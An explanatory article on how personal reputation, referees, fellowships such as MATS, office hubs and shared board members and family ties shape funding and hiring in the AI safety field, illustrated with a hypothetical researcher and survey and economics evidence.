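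Green-Lowe also complained that funders rarely explain their decisions. He suspected that the grantmakers' similar backgrounds were part of the problem, so in June 2025 he looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF on LinkedIn and their employers' websites. He found six people who had worked in philanthropy or at nonprofits outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade in a senior fundraising post, three had worked at ordinary nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held jobs unrelated to grantmaking. He found nobody who had awarded grants at a traditional foundation. He sent a draft to the five funders before publishing, and several people offered corrections, which he said didn't affect his main point.

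He had a stake in the result, since all five funders had rejected him. His count also depends on what people put in their profiles and whom he included. It left out Carl Robichaud of Longview because he didn't work on AI, though he had run nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade. The picture has since changed a little. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, where he led teams whose work included grantmaking.

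Still, anyone can check the basic finding from public profiles, and it fits the field's history of hiring from its own circles. It is good evidence that grantmakers in 2025 had similar career histories, which makes them more likely to know the same referees and find the same kinds of applicant convincing. Green-Lowe didn't compare the results of their grants with anyone else's, so the finding is much weaker evidence that they chose badly.

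In 2023 EA Funds announced that the chair of the LTFF, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down so that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy could become more separate. One stated aim was to bring more varied opinions into funding decisions.

### Would written scoring rules help?

Green-Lowe proposed that funders publish detailed criteria and give points for each. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding in which independent judges scored applications this way. A grantmaker could still overrule the total, but would have to write down why. This would make it harder to favour a friend without noticing.

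One grantmaker objected that applicants would try to game such rules. If a funder gave points for meetings with congressional officials, for example, an advocacy group might arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that few people would bother to game a five-page set of rules for a million-dollar grant. A manager at the LTFF objected that the fund had no common criteria to publish because it deliberately chose managers with different principles. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager publish their own.

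Gaming is a real danger when a funder can count only crude things like meetings, and research is harder to score than beds in a homeless shelter. But the fear of gaming is a better argument against publishing exact point values than against using them privately. Written rules wouldn't remove reputation from the decision, since most funders would want to give points for an applicant's track record, but the rules would make it clearer how much reputation counted and whether a referee's praise had counted twice.

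The newest schemes mostly don't prescribe how evaluators should score applications. Lightcone Commons, for example, lets evaluators choose their own scoring rules and encourages them to explain their choices and argue with one another in writing. Donors can read these arguments and decide whom to follow. This helps donors catch poor judgements, but applicants know less in advance about what will count.

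### What a past grant is worth

If Hanna gets the grant, she can mention it in her next application. A second funder may take it as a sign that someone has already checked her, especially if that funder has little time to do so itself. Mowshowitz noticed in 2021 that evaluators copied earlier results and that organisations used past funding to raise more.

A past grant is a weaker credential if it produced little. In another of the LTFF's invented examples, a computer science graduate had already received money to learn about AI safety, without substantial results, and now wanted $85,000 to change subject. The fund would have supported this person only if it had enough money to return to its old threshold of 2.0. SFF warns previous grantees that past funding doesn't guarantee more, and it changes its recommenders every round, so returning applicants will often face new ones.

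SFF's 2025 figures also show that later judges don't always follow the first. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 from speculators before the recommenders considered it, and they recommended only $85,000. In total, early grants exceeded the final recommendations by $590,000, a small part of the $34 million. The small excess is reassuring about the clearest cases of disagreement, but it can't show how often an early grant made a recommender more generous.

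A rejected application can also stay in circulation longer than it used to. Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so Hanna might reach a dozen evaluators without filling in another form. In future rounds, those evaluators will also be able to see earlier comments on organisations that have applied before, if the commenters chose to share them widely. Everyone on the platform except the applicants can read such comments.

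## How a reputation becomes a job

A grant like Hanna's lasts six months, and after that she may want a salary. The usual route to a job in AI safety starts with an introductory course and a fellowship under an experienced mentor. The fellow then produces a paper or a forum post, gets a reference from the mentor and does a work trial, which is a short period of real or realistic work that lets an employer judge them before hiring. If the trial goes well, they receive an offer. Not everyone takes every step, but each one can give somebody in the field a reason to vouch for the newcomer.

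Employers recommend much the same route. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarises what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said about hiring. For training, they most often suggested BlueDot's courses on the basics of AI safety, followed by a handful of fellowships, including MATS. Several thought a course or fellowship could give talented people enough background for most jobs, but not for technical research. They also urged applicants to publish their work and get to know people at events.

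Hanna wants to do technical research, so she applies to MATS.

### Getting into MATS

MATS first asks applicants for their background, some written answers and the names of two referees, and gives them a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who get through take longer tests and apply to particular mentors, and MATS may contact their referees. The mentors then interview the applicants they like, often set them a task, and rank them. Fellows in the winter 2027 programme get $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 worth of computing.

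About 2,200 people applied to MATS in summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or one in eighteen. Three cohorts earlier, 878 people had applied. These figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applicants' records. It isn't on MATS's website, but its number of places matches the 120 fellows MATS announced in *Summer 2026*. A language model screened the applications and scored them against set criteria before mentors reviewed them, so a famous referee could do little for someone who failed at that stage.

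Applying takes a lot of work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on a MATS application that ended with a work test and no offer.

MATS says that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In its call for summer 2026 applications, it gave a figure of about 80% and said that around a tenth of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. But someone who can beat seventeen other applicants might well have found a job without MATS. Some fellowships lead more directly to jobs at a single employer. More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's fellowship joined the company full-time.

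Alumni credit their skills as well as their connections. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly successful alumni, who may prefer to think that skill got them the job. Still, three of the four most common answers concern how an employer sees the person or who the person knows.

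### Who chooses the mentors?

MATS mentors decide which fellows get in and later write their references, so it matters how MATS picks its mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants for MATS out of ten, and it generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged 5 to 7 to get a wider range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases.

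The advisers came from frontier labs' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. MATS calls the result a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors and mentors select fellows. It published the process but not the advisers' names or what they said about anyone. One reader replied that people would trust the system more if MATS listed the names.

Employers trust a MATS mentor's opinion of Hanna partly because people at labs, nonprofits and funders have already approved of the mentor. But this chain of approval also means that more decisions depend on the same people's judgement. If the advisers rate Hanna's school of thought poorly, she may not find a suitable mentor, and employers who might have hired her may never hear of her.

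### Why a known mentor's word carries weight

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewer, John Teichman, concluded that the "dominant hiring signal" for technical jobs was having worked with the candidate, or hearing strong praise from a trusted colleague who had. It counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. He attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. An organisation with nobody free to supervise a beginner can't risk hiring one who turns out to need a lot of help. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers wanted people who could work independently from the start.

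MATS stands to benefit from the finding, since it promotes this kind of evidence to employers. But the explanation is plausible, and it shows why employers give a professor's praise so little weight, which might otherwise seem unfair. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A hiring manager who doesn't know the professor can't tell what "brilliant" means, but she may know that a certain MATS mentor has used the word only twice in five years.

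The table uses invented percentages to give a rough idea of how large the difference can be. In this example, half the finalists for a job are strong, and a referee either praises a candidate warmly or gives a lukewarm answer.

| Referee | Praises strong candidates | Praises weak candidates | Chance the candidate is strong after warm praise | Chance after a lukewarm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
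| Professor who praises nearly everyone | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Mentor who praises selectively | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The professor's praise barely changes the odds, while the mentor's raises them from 50% to 82%. A candidate who knows only professors therefore can't quickly catch up by collecting more letters from them.

*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, part of the same analysis of MATS applicants, groups them by where their referees worked. Of the 250 who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, 19.6% got onto at least one mentor's ranked list, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Some of the others had no referee on record, often because they had dropped out early. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to about 9%, which still leaves a large gap.

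Much of that gap probably comes from applicants' experience and knowledge rather than from the referee. People with a referee at a safety organisation have often worked at one, and they know more about the subject. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the final stage, having such a referee predicted who would make a list only slightly better than chance. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

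It is harder to tell whether these referees pick out better researchers. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Mentors later gave those with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. Among 59 of the fellows, knowing where the referee worked did not help predict mentors' ratings beyond the scores that reviewers had already given the applications. The sample is small, though, and leaves out everyone MATS rejected. The data also show only who employed the referee, not how strongly the referee recommended the fellow.

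MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors could rate every departing fellow on the same qualities, such as independence, speed and research taste (the ability to spot promising questions). Employers could then compare fellows, and after a few years somebody could check which mentors' ratings had been right.

### Calls the candidate never hears about

An employer can also ask people an applicant didn't choose as referees. Suppose Hanna has finished MATS, applied to a nonprofit and named two referees. The hiring manager sees that he knows her co-author on the fellowship project, so he messages that person. He might also ask her former desk neighbour, or the grant evaluator who once funded her. Hanna doesn't find out whom he asked, what they said or how well they remembered her work, so she can't correct any mistakes.

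Nobody seems to have counted how often AI safety employers do this. A call takes very little effort in a field where the manager already has the other person's number, and if employers value a trusted colleague's opinion as highly as MATS found, they have good reason to ask for it. The call can also protect people, because a former colleague may mention bullying or faked results that a referee chosen by the candidate would not.

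A lukewarm answer can be enough to end an application. In the table, even the professor who praises nearly everyone lowers the estimated chance that a candidate is strong from 50% to 25% by not praising her. The more generous referees usually are, the more unusual a lukewarm answer looks. The manager rarely needs to investigate further, because there are other good candidates. One employer interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance.

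This is a reasonable way for the employer to save time, but it can be quite unfair to Hanna. Her co-author may have sounded lukewarm because he was busy, hardly knew her, or grew up where people are sparing with praise. If three employers ask him, the same vague answer could lose her three jobs, and the rejections would look ordinary to her.

The candidate has reason to be more careful too. One person trying to enter the field said in the same interviews that they hold back criticism of hiring processes when the organisation also serves as a reference and is close to others they may approach later. No employer had threatened them, but they could see that a small group of connected people could affect both their current application and the next.

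Organisations may soon share records of rejections more easily as well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, whose author had been rejected several times and collected letters from more than 20 organisations, proposes a shared database that would show what kind of reject each applicant was, for example a "near miss" or a "long-shot". According to the post, someone is already building one. It could help a near miss find a place elsewhere without starting again, but an applicant labelled a long-shot might never learn why other programmes lost interest.

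### What economists have found about referrals

Hiring through acquaintances is common outside AI safety too. *Referral Hire Presence*, by Pieper and colleagues, cites estimates that organisations fill 30% to 50% of their openings through employee referrals.

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) is the most useful comparison of referred and other workers. It uses personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their skills appeared similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they were much less likely to quit and earned slightly more.

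The two exceptions on performance were that referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. The firms also made 21% to 39% more profit from referred workers, according to Pieper and colleagues, though the researchers could calculate this only for call centres and trucking. In an earlier version of the study, Burks and colleagues traced the extra profit to people whom highly productive workers had referred.

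A safety nonprofit that hires its staff's acquaintances can therefore expect them to stay longer, but it shouldn't assume that they will do better work. The patent findings are the best evidence that they might, because inventing is closer to research than answering phones is. The finding about productive referrers also supports giving more weight to referrals from good researchers than to those from merely well-connected ones.

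These studies compared people who got their jobs in different ways, so other differences between them could explain part of the results. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by introducing referral schemes in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. The schemes reduced staff turnover by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the reduction came from workers who had not been referred. The researchers' best explanation is that staff liked having a say in hiring. If the same is true in a research group, an employer could get some of the benefit by letting the team help choose among candidates they don't know.

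Larger bonuses at the grocery chain brought in more referrals but worse ones. AI safety mentors don't usually need a bonus to recommend a fellow, but they look good when their fellows get good jobs, which can tempt them to overpraise. Mentors who praise too many people will eventually lose credibility, which should limit this temptation if employers remember who praised whom.

Asking more people for recommendations tends to yield fewer new names in a small field than in a large company. Ten employees of a trucking firm will probably recommend people from ten different circles of friends, while ten researchers in Berkeley may all think of the same three former MATS fellows. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists other drawbacks of referrals, including nepotism, a staff who are too alike, and fewer chances for under-represented minorities.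 All of these are likely to be worse if most employers in a field ask the same people.

### Getting in without a connection

Of the 189 applicants whom at least one MATS mentor wanted in summer 2026, 140 had either no referee on record or referees only from outside AI safety organisations. A good reference from inside the field improves the odds, but it isn't a requirement for this programme.

One of the autumn 2026 fellows described such a case in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The writer had studied mathematics and computer science but had no experience in AI safety or machine learning on their CV. They did badly on a coding test, and eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to turned them down, as did two other fellowships. The ninth group, OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes and accepted them. They thought an essay proposing an original research idea had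 won them the interview. They also suspected that having written a mathematics paper with a well-known figure helped, so reputation in another field may have played some part.

Work tests are supposed to give people like this a fair chance. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one MATS group that gives applicants a five-hour take-home test. A test like this can let applicants with unfamiliar CVs show their ability, and it would do so better if the markers didn't know whose answers they were reading. *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentions one employer whose candidates with the most impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

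Some tests measure the wrong thing, however. MATS used a standard coding test for several cohorts. High scorers were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores were unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Everything in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Anyone with strong evidence from a trusted colleague would sensibly rely on it over a test like that, which makes the preference for acquaintances that Alex Altair described to Transformer easier to understand.

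Employers learn more from a longer trial, but it also costs more. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work alone. Others wanted four-week trials so they could see four or five times as many people. Either length is hard for candidates who have a job or a family, or who need a visa.

Open advertising is common. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts the AI safety and security openings on 80,000 Hours' job board over three years. They averaged about 1,200 a year, more than the whole field's estimated headcount in 2025, though the board covers a wider range of work than that estimate. Advertising a job lets strangers know they can apply, but it doesn't show whether the person hired was already a friend of the employer.

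Frontier labs also hire many people through ordinary technology recruitment, which has little to do with AI safety's social circles, so a good name on LessWrong may matter very little for these jobs. MATS's interviewees said that labs usually assign the work of putting safety methods into products to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. For that work, a safety fellowship is a weaker credential than years of software engineering. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half of the lab positions on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills. People can learn these skills outside AI safety, for example at a bank.

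There is no reliable figure for the labs' share of all safety jobs. The 2025 headcount put it at just under an eighth, which is probably too low, and it is hard to say which of a lab's engineers count as safety staff. The labs influence careers more than that share suggests, because their researchers mentor so many fellows.

Personal connections seem to matter most for generalists, the people who run operations, programmes and events. Fellowships mainly select researchers, so *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that a generalist's most promising way into the field is through people they know. Finance and legal jobs are easier for outsiders to get because they require less knowledge of AI safety.

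*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as policy, law and technology. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and one interviewee said a CV might get 30 seconds of attention. Five people involved in hiring said their questions about values really tested familiarity with the community: which events the candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary.

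Summer 2026 applicants to MATS also had to rank the risks from AI, and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score for how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. Employers have good reason to want staff who care about the problem, and a score like this is an easy way to spot people who have never thought about it. But someone who has thought about it for years and disagrees with the reference ordering could also get a low score.

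Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. Five had put their energy into their own projects, and some had registered organisations or started consultancies.

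## What living near Berkeley, San Francisco, London or Oxford adds

When Hanna's MATS fellowship in Berkeley ends, she can stay or go home to Leipzig and work remotely. Berkeley is a hub, where many AI safety people work and meet. At lunch there she might sit next to a researcher who is stuck on the same problem, or hear that a nonprofit wants to hire two people before it advertises the jobs. The people she eats with will also learn how she thinks, so they can later vouch for her. In Leipzig she can read the same papers and job boards, but hardly anyone in the field will know what she is like to work with.

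Figures on how many AI safety jobs begin with informal, in-person conversations are hard to find. The best evidence on the effects of proximity comes from other sciences.

### What happens when scientists become neighbours

Scientists who work near each other collaborate more, but that may be because collaborators choose to be close. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2017) avoided this problem by studying labs on the Jussieu campus in Paris, which had to move out in turn during a 17-year asbestos removal. The economist Matt Clancy explains that the labs went wherever there was space and had little say in where. Some therefore got new neighbours and others lost old ones, for reasons unrelated to their research.

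Becoming neighbours made two labs about 3.5 times as likely to do research together. The effect came mostly from labs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Neighbouring labs that later had to separate didn't collaborate any less. Clancy concludes that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship but much less for keeping one going.

Neighbouring labs came to study more similar topics and cite more of the same papers. If the same happens in AI safety's shared offices, people there will understand one another's work better, but their opinions of it will be less independent.

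*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested much briefer contact at Harvard Medical School. It randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, and the effect was larger if they had the same specialisation.

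However, the chance of a joint application rose only from 0.16% to 0.28%, or about one extra application for every 830 pairs. An office of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, so the same increase there would produce about six. The scientists in the experiment already worked for the same institution, yet many potential partners hadn't found each other. Hanna could easily live in Berkeley for a year and meet few useful people if nobody brought them together.

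Working at a distance may also be worse for some kinds of research. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. Teams spread over several places were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, and their members collaborated more on technical tasks than on coming up with ideas. The study was observational, so the two kinds of team may have differed in other ways.

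These studies measured collaboration, not reputation, and none looked at AI safety. They do suggest that if Hanna went home after a long stay, she could keep the working relationships she had already made and would mainly lose the chance to make new ones.

### How to get a desk

Most of the places where people in AI safety meet select who can come in. The entry conditions in the table come from Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, FAR.AI's *Programs*, the *Membership overview* of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trajan House current goals and updates*, and announcements by Lighthaven and Mox.

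| Place | Who can come | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | People already working full-time on AI safety can apply for a visit of three to six months | Constellation pays for travel, housing and meals, but not a salary; visitors should come about three days a week |
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Individuals and organisations can apply | Free for up to four weeks, then a fee that covers costs |
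| Lighthaven, Berkeley | People attending an event | Organisers hire the campus, at prices that vary with what they could find elsewhere |
| Mox, San Francisco | Members, and staff of partner organisations such as Redwood and MIRI | Partners' staff can visit free twice a month |
| LISA, London | Individuals can apply as visiting members; organisations can apply for desks or offices | LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion |
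| Trajan House, Oxford | Organisations, independent researchers and visitors can apply | Trial visits are possible |

Constellation is probably the most useful of these places for meeting people. Its *Astra Fellowship* page advertises access to more than 300 weekly visitors. That is over a quarter of the field's 2025 headcount, although the field has grown since then and some visitors may work on other things. Visiting fellows get lunch and dinner on weekdays, and staff introduce them to others in their area.

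Anyone can recommend a visitor to Constellation by email, so it helps to know someone there already. But in its 2025 call for applications, Constellation asked for people who hadn't spent much time in the office and said it wanted to help those outside the Bay Area. The visitor scheme therefore brings in people new to the office, provided they already work in the field. For longer stays, Constellation offers continuing access to "select individuals and teams".

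Newcomers can instead apply to Astra, a five-month fellowship that pays $8,400 a month. Constellation reports that more than 80% of its first group now work full-time in AI safety. As with MATS, some might have found such jobs anyway.

A month at FAR.Labs is easier to arrange and might improve Hanna's chances of getting a grant. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the office, also gives out money from a $12 million grant by Coefficient Giving. It says it has too little time to evaluate open applications, so it considers only researchers whom established experts nominate. Working at FAR.Labs could help her meet such an expert. It isn't necessary, though, since the grantees FAR.AI lists all work at universities, one of them in Zurich.

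Mox considers applications for full membership faster when the applicant already visits through a partner organisation. In London, LISA planned a "rigorous selection process" that would rely on its advisory board. According to LISA's opening announcement, that board included Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which was one of the first tenants. Tenants have good reason to want a say in who sits next to them, but this means an applicant's prospective neighbours may help decide whether to let her in.

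At Lighthaven, by contrast, outside organisations run most of the events. EAGxBerkeley, a conference held there in August 2026, was open by application to about 500 people from the Bay Area. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) counts more than 35 programmes and large events at the venue in a year. Lightcone also runs LessWrong, and one of its own events shows how time at a venue can add to an online reputation.

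In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay at Lighthaven and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. Many of them were good writers before they came, so the stay probably explains only part of the gap. Some may also have upvoted posts by people they were staying with.

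### Houses, parties and dating

People in the field also form opinions of one another outside work. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Some people in EA and rationalist circles only live with, date and spend their free time online with others in those circles. This is a journalist's description, so it doesn't show how common such social lives are.

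Suppose Hanna moves into a group house where several people from these circles share the rent and often their meals. After three months, a housemate who hires for a nonprofit knows whether Hanna keeps her promises and admits her mistakes, which would be hard to learn in an afternoon interview. But the housemate also knows that Hanna leaves dishes in the sink and goes to bed when the others start arguing about AI. If a colleague asks the housemate about Hanna, the answer will probably mix all of this together.

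Parties have a similar effect on more people. A grantmaker might hear about a project there months before its application arrives, and remember the person who described it well. Someone who is shy, doesn't drink or has to put children to bed gets fewer of these chances, however good their work is.

When a couple who share a house, an office and most of their friends break up, one of them can lose a home and several professional supporters in the same week. Funders have rules about grants to a partner, but no such rules cover what mutual friends say in private.

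None of this is unique to AI safety. Transformer points out that academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have finding jobs at the same university. Its sources thought people in AI safety generally handled these ties in good faith.

An applicant's friendships can affect much of a grant panel at once. Lightcone says that about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders have historically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, and that its staff are friends with many of the people the fund tends to recruit. It says this substantially reduces how much money it gets. The figure of one half is a rough estimate that Lightcone gave while asking for donations. But if it is nearly right, an applicant at the centre of Berkeley's social life can have personal ties to half of a panel whose members are supposed to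 judge separately.

### Oxford, London and the numbers

Oxford used to play a much larger role in AI safety. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was based there from 2005 and helped start research on AI alignment and AI governance. By the institute's account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

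The institute had shared Trajan House with the Global Priorities Institute, another research group in the philosophy faculty. The University of Oxford's *Trajan House* says the university leased about half of the building for the two institutes and the Centre for Effective Altruism leased the other half. The Global Priorities Institute has also closed, according to the accounts of Effective Ventures (2025), the charity that used to run the building. In 2022, Effective Ventures also bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported its sale in February.

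Oxford's remaining community is smaller but still well connected. The Centre for Effective Altruism has run Trajan House since August 2025, and the other main tenant is Forethought, a research organisation. The building has room for three to five more groups. People from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic also work there, so a researcher who comes in for lunch might sit beside someone from one of the field's largest funders.

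Some of the work has moved to London. GovAI, which studies AI policy and once had its office in Trajan House, tried out shared desks and networking events at a new London office in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI's job advertisement *Head of Community and Partnerships* describes plans to make the office a "central node" for AI governance in the city.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, gave people another reason to be in London. LASR Labs, a research programme whose participants work full-time at LISA, lists the institute, Apollo, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving among the places that have hired its alumni. London was already a hub when the institute opened. Google DeepMind had been there since 2010, and LISA, which later received £640,000 from Open Philanthropy, had opened two months before the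 institute.

A reliable count of AI safety jobs by city is hard to find, but fellowships give some idea of the pattern. Most MATS fellows in summer 2026 were due to work in Berkeley and a few in London, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. GovAI had 74 fellows in 2025, with groups in London and Washington.

There are better figures for members of effective altruism, many of whom have nothing to do with AI. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London, 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most lived outside the major hubs. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* put the Bay Area at 9% and London at 7%, so London took first place because the Bay Area's share fell. Elsey and Moss warn against reading too much into such changes, since a keen local organiser can persuade more people to answer.

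The most committed members are much more concentrated in hubs than members overall. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with about half in London and Washington and 24% in the United States as a whole. Moving to a hub may make people more involved, but people who are already very involved also have the most reason to move.

### Who can't come, and what helps

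Hanna is a German citizen, so she needs permission to work in the United States. MATS offers London as a fallback for fellows who can't get an American visa, and Constellation advises visitors on applying for one. But the UK has its own immigration rules, and a fellow who goes to London won't meet most of the people in Berkeley.

Constellation's visiting fellows don't pay Berkeley rents, but they need an income from somewhere else. Applicants without one can say so, and Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help them look for funding. Parents have a harder problem, because they must either find someone to look after their children for three to six months or move the whole family. People who need to be home by six also get less out of the free dinners.

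Distance excludes many more people. A researcher in Manila, for example, can't drop in at Constellation to see whether it suits her. About 80% of respondents to the 2024 EA survey lived in the United States or Europe, including Britain. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, about half of them in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

Local groups give people some company where there is no hub. In many countries, between 40% and 80% of respondents belonged to an EA group, compared with 22% in the United States and 26% in Britain, though Elsey and Moss point out that group members may be the easiest people to reach in a small country. Respondents in the rest of Europe were also slightly more satisfied with the community, rating it 7.4 out of 10, compared with about 7 in Britain and the United States. This was partly because they had joined more recently. But a group in Leipzig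 is unlikely to include anyone who awards grants, so it can give Hanna support and advice more easily than a useful reference.

The Jussieu study is encouraging for someone who can travel but not move. If physical closeness matters mainly at the start, a few months at Constellation or four free weeks at FAR.Labs could lead to contacts that last for years. A visit would help most if Hanna worked on something with the people she met, because a colleague who has only had lunch with her can't say much about her research.

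Fully remote programmes would help people who can't travel. OpenAI's current safety fellowship lets fellows work remotely or from a desk at Constellation in Berkeley, with OpenAI mentors and a group of peers either way. After it ends in February 2027, OpenAI could compare how many fellows from each group find jobs in the field, although those who chose Berkeley may already have been keener to stay in the field.

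## Shared board members, advisers, staff and family ties

Suppose Hanna's fellowship leads to a job at an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Her first assignment is a model from the lab where her MATS mentor works. She may judge it fairly, but she will probably want him to recommend her again one day, and readers of her report won't know that he wrote her last reference.

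If Hanna had worked at the lab herself, she would have created an interlock, a tie between two organisations formed when one person serves both, either at the same time or one after the other. People in AI safety argue most about interlocks between funders, frontier labs and the evaluators who check the labs' claims. Marriages and friendships can have similar effects, though they are harder to count.

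### Counting interlocks

To count interlocks, a researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, and writes 1 where the person has served and 0 elsewhere. Here is an invented example.

| Person | Fund | Lab | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the fund's and the lab's numbers in each row and adding the results gives the number of people they share: (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2, who are Ana and Chloe. The fund and the evaluator also share two people, Ben and Chloe, while the lab and the evaluator share only Chloe. For a large table A, a computer can count the shared people for every pair of organisations at once by calculating the matrix product AᵀA, which has each organisation's own headcount on the diagonal.

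Chloe accounts for three of the five ties. Someone who has served n organisations creates n(n − 1)/2 ties between them, so a person with five past employers adds ten lines to a network diagram. A few people with long CVs can therefore make a diagram look alarmingly dense. Dates also matter, because if Ana left the fund before she joined the lab, she could never have voted on a grant to her own employer, although she may still have friends at the fund.

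Sociologists have long studied interlocks, the ties between companies that share directors. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (1996), Mark Mizruchi's review of this research, found inconsistent evidence on whether interlocks made companies more profitable, but they did help to predict some of what companies did. For example, Gerald Davis found in 1991 that companies were more likely to adopt a "poison pill", a defence against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby found in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (2009) that companies were more likely to start backdating stock options, a trick that made executives' pay more valuable, if they shared a director with a company that already did it.

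Practices, including bad ones, can therefore spread through shared directors. But these findings are more relevant to AI safety's board members and trustees than to its ordinary staff, because directors vote on the decisions in these studies, while a researcher who once worked for a funder usually has no such vote.

### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. She and Karnofsky are now married.

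Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes more ties. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was then one of Anthropic's four board members. Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. By 2023, Asana and OpenAI shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic.

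Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. All five of the first trustees, in 2023, had some link to Open Philanthropy:

- Zach Robinson had worked there for three years.
- Paul Christiano had advised it.
- Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, had been founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.
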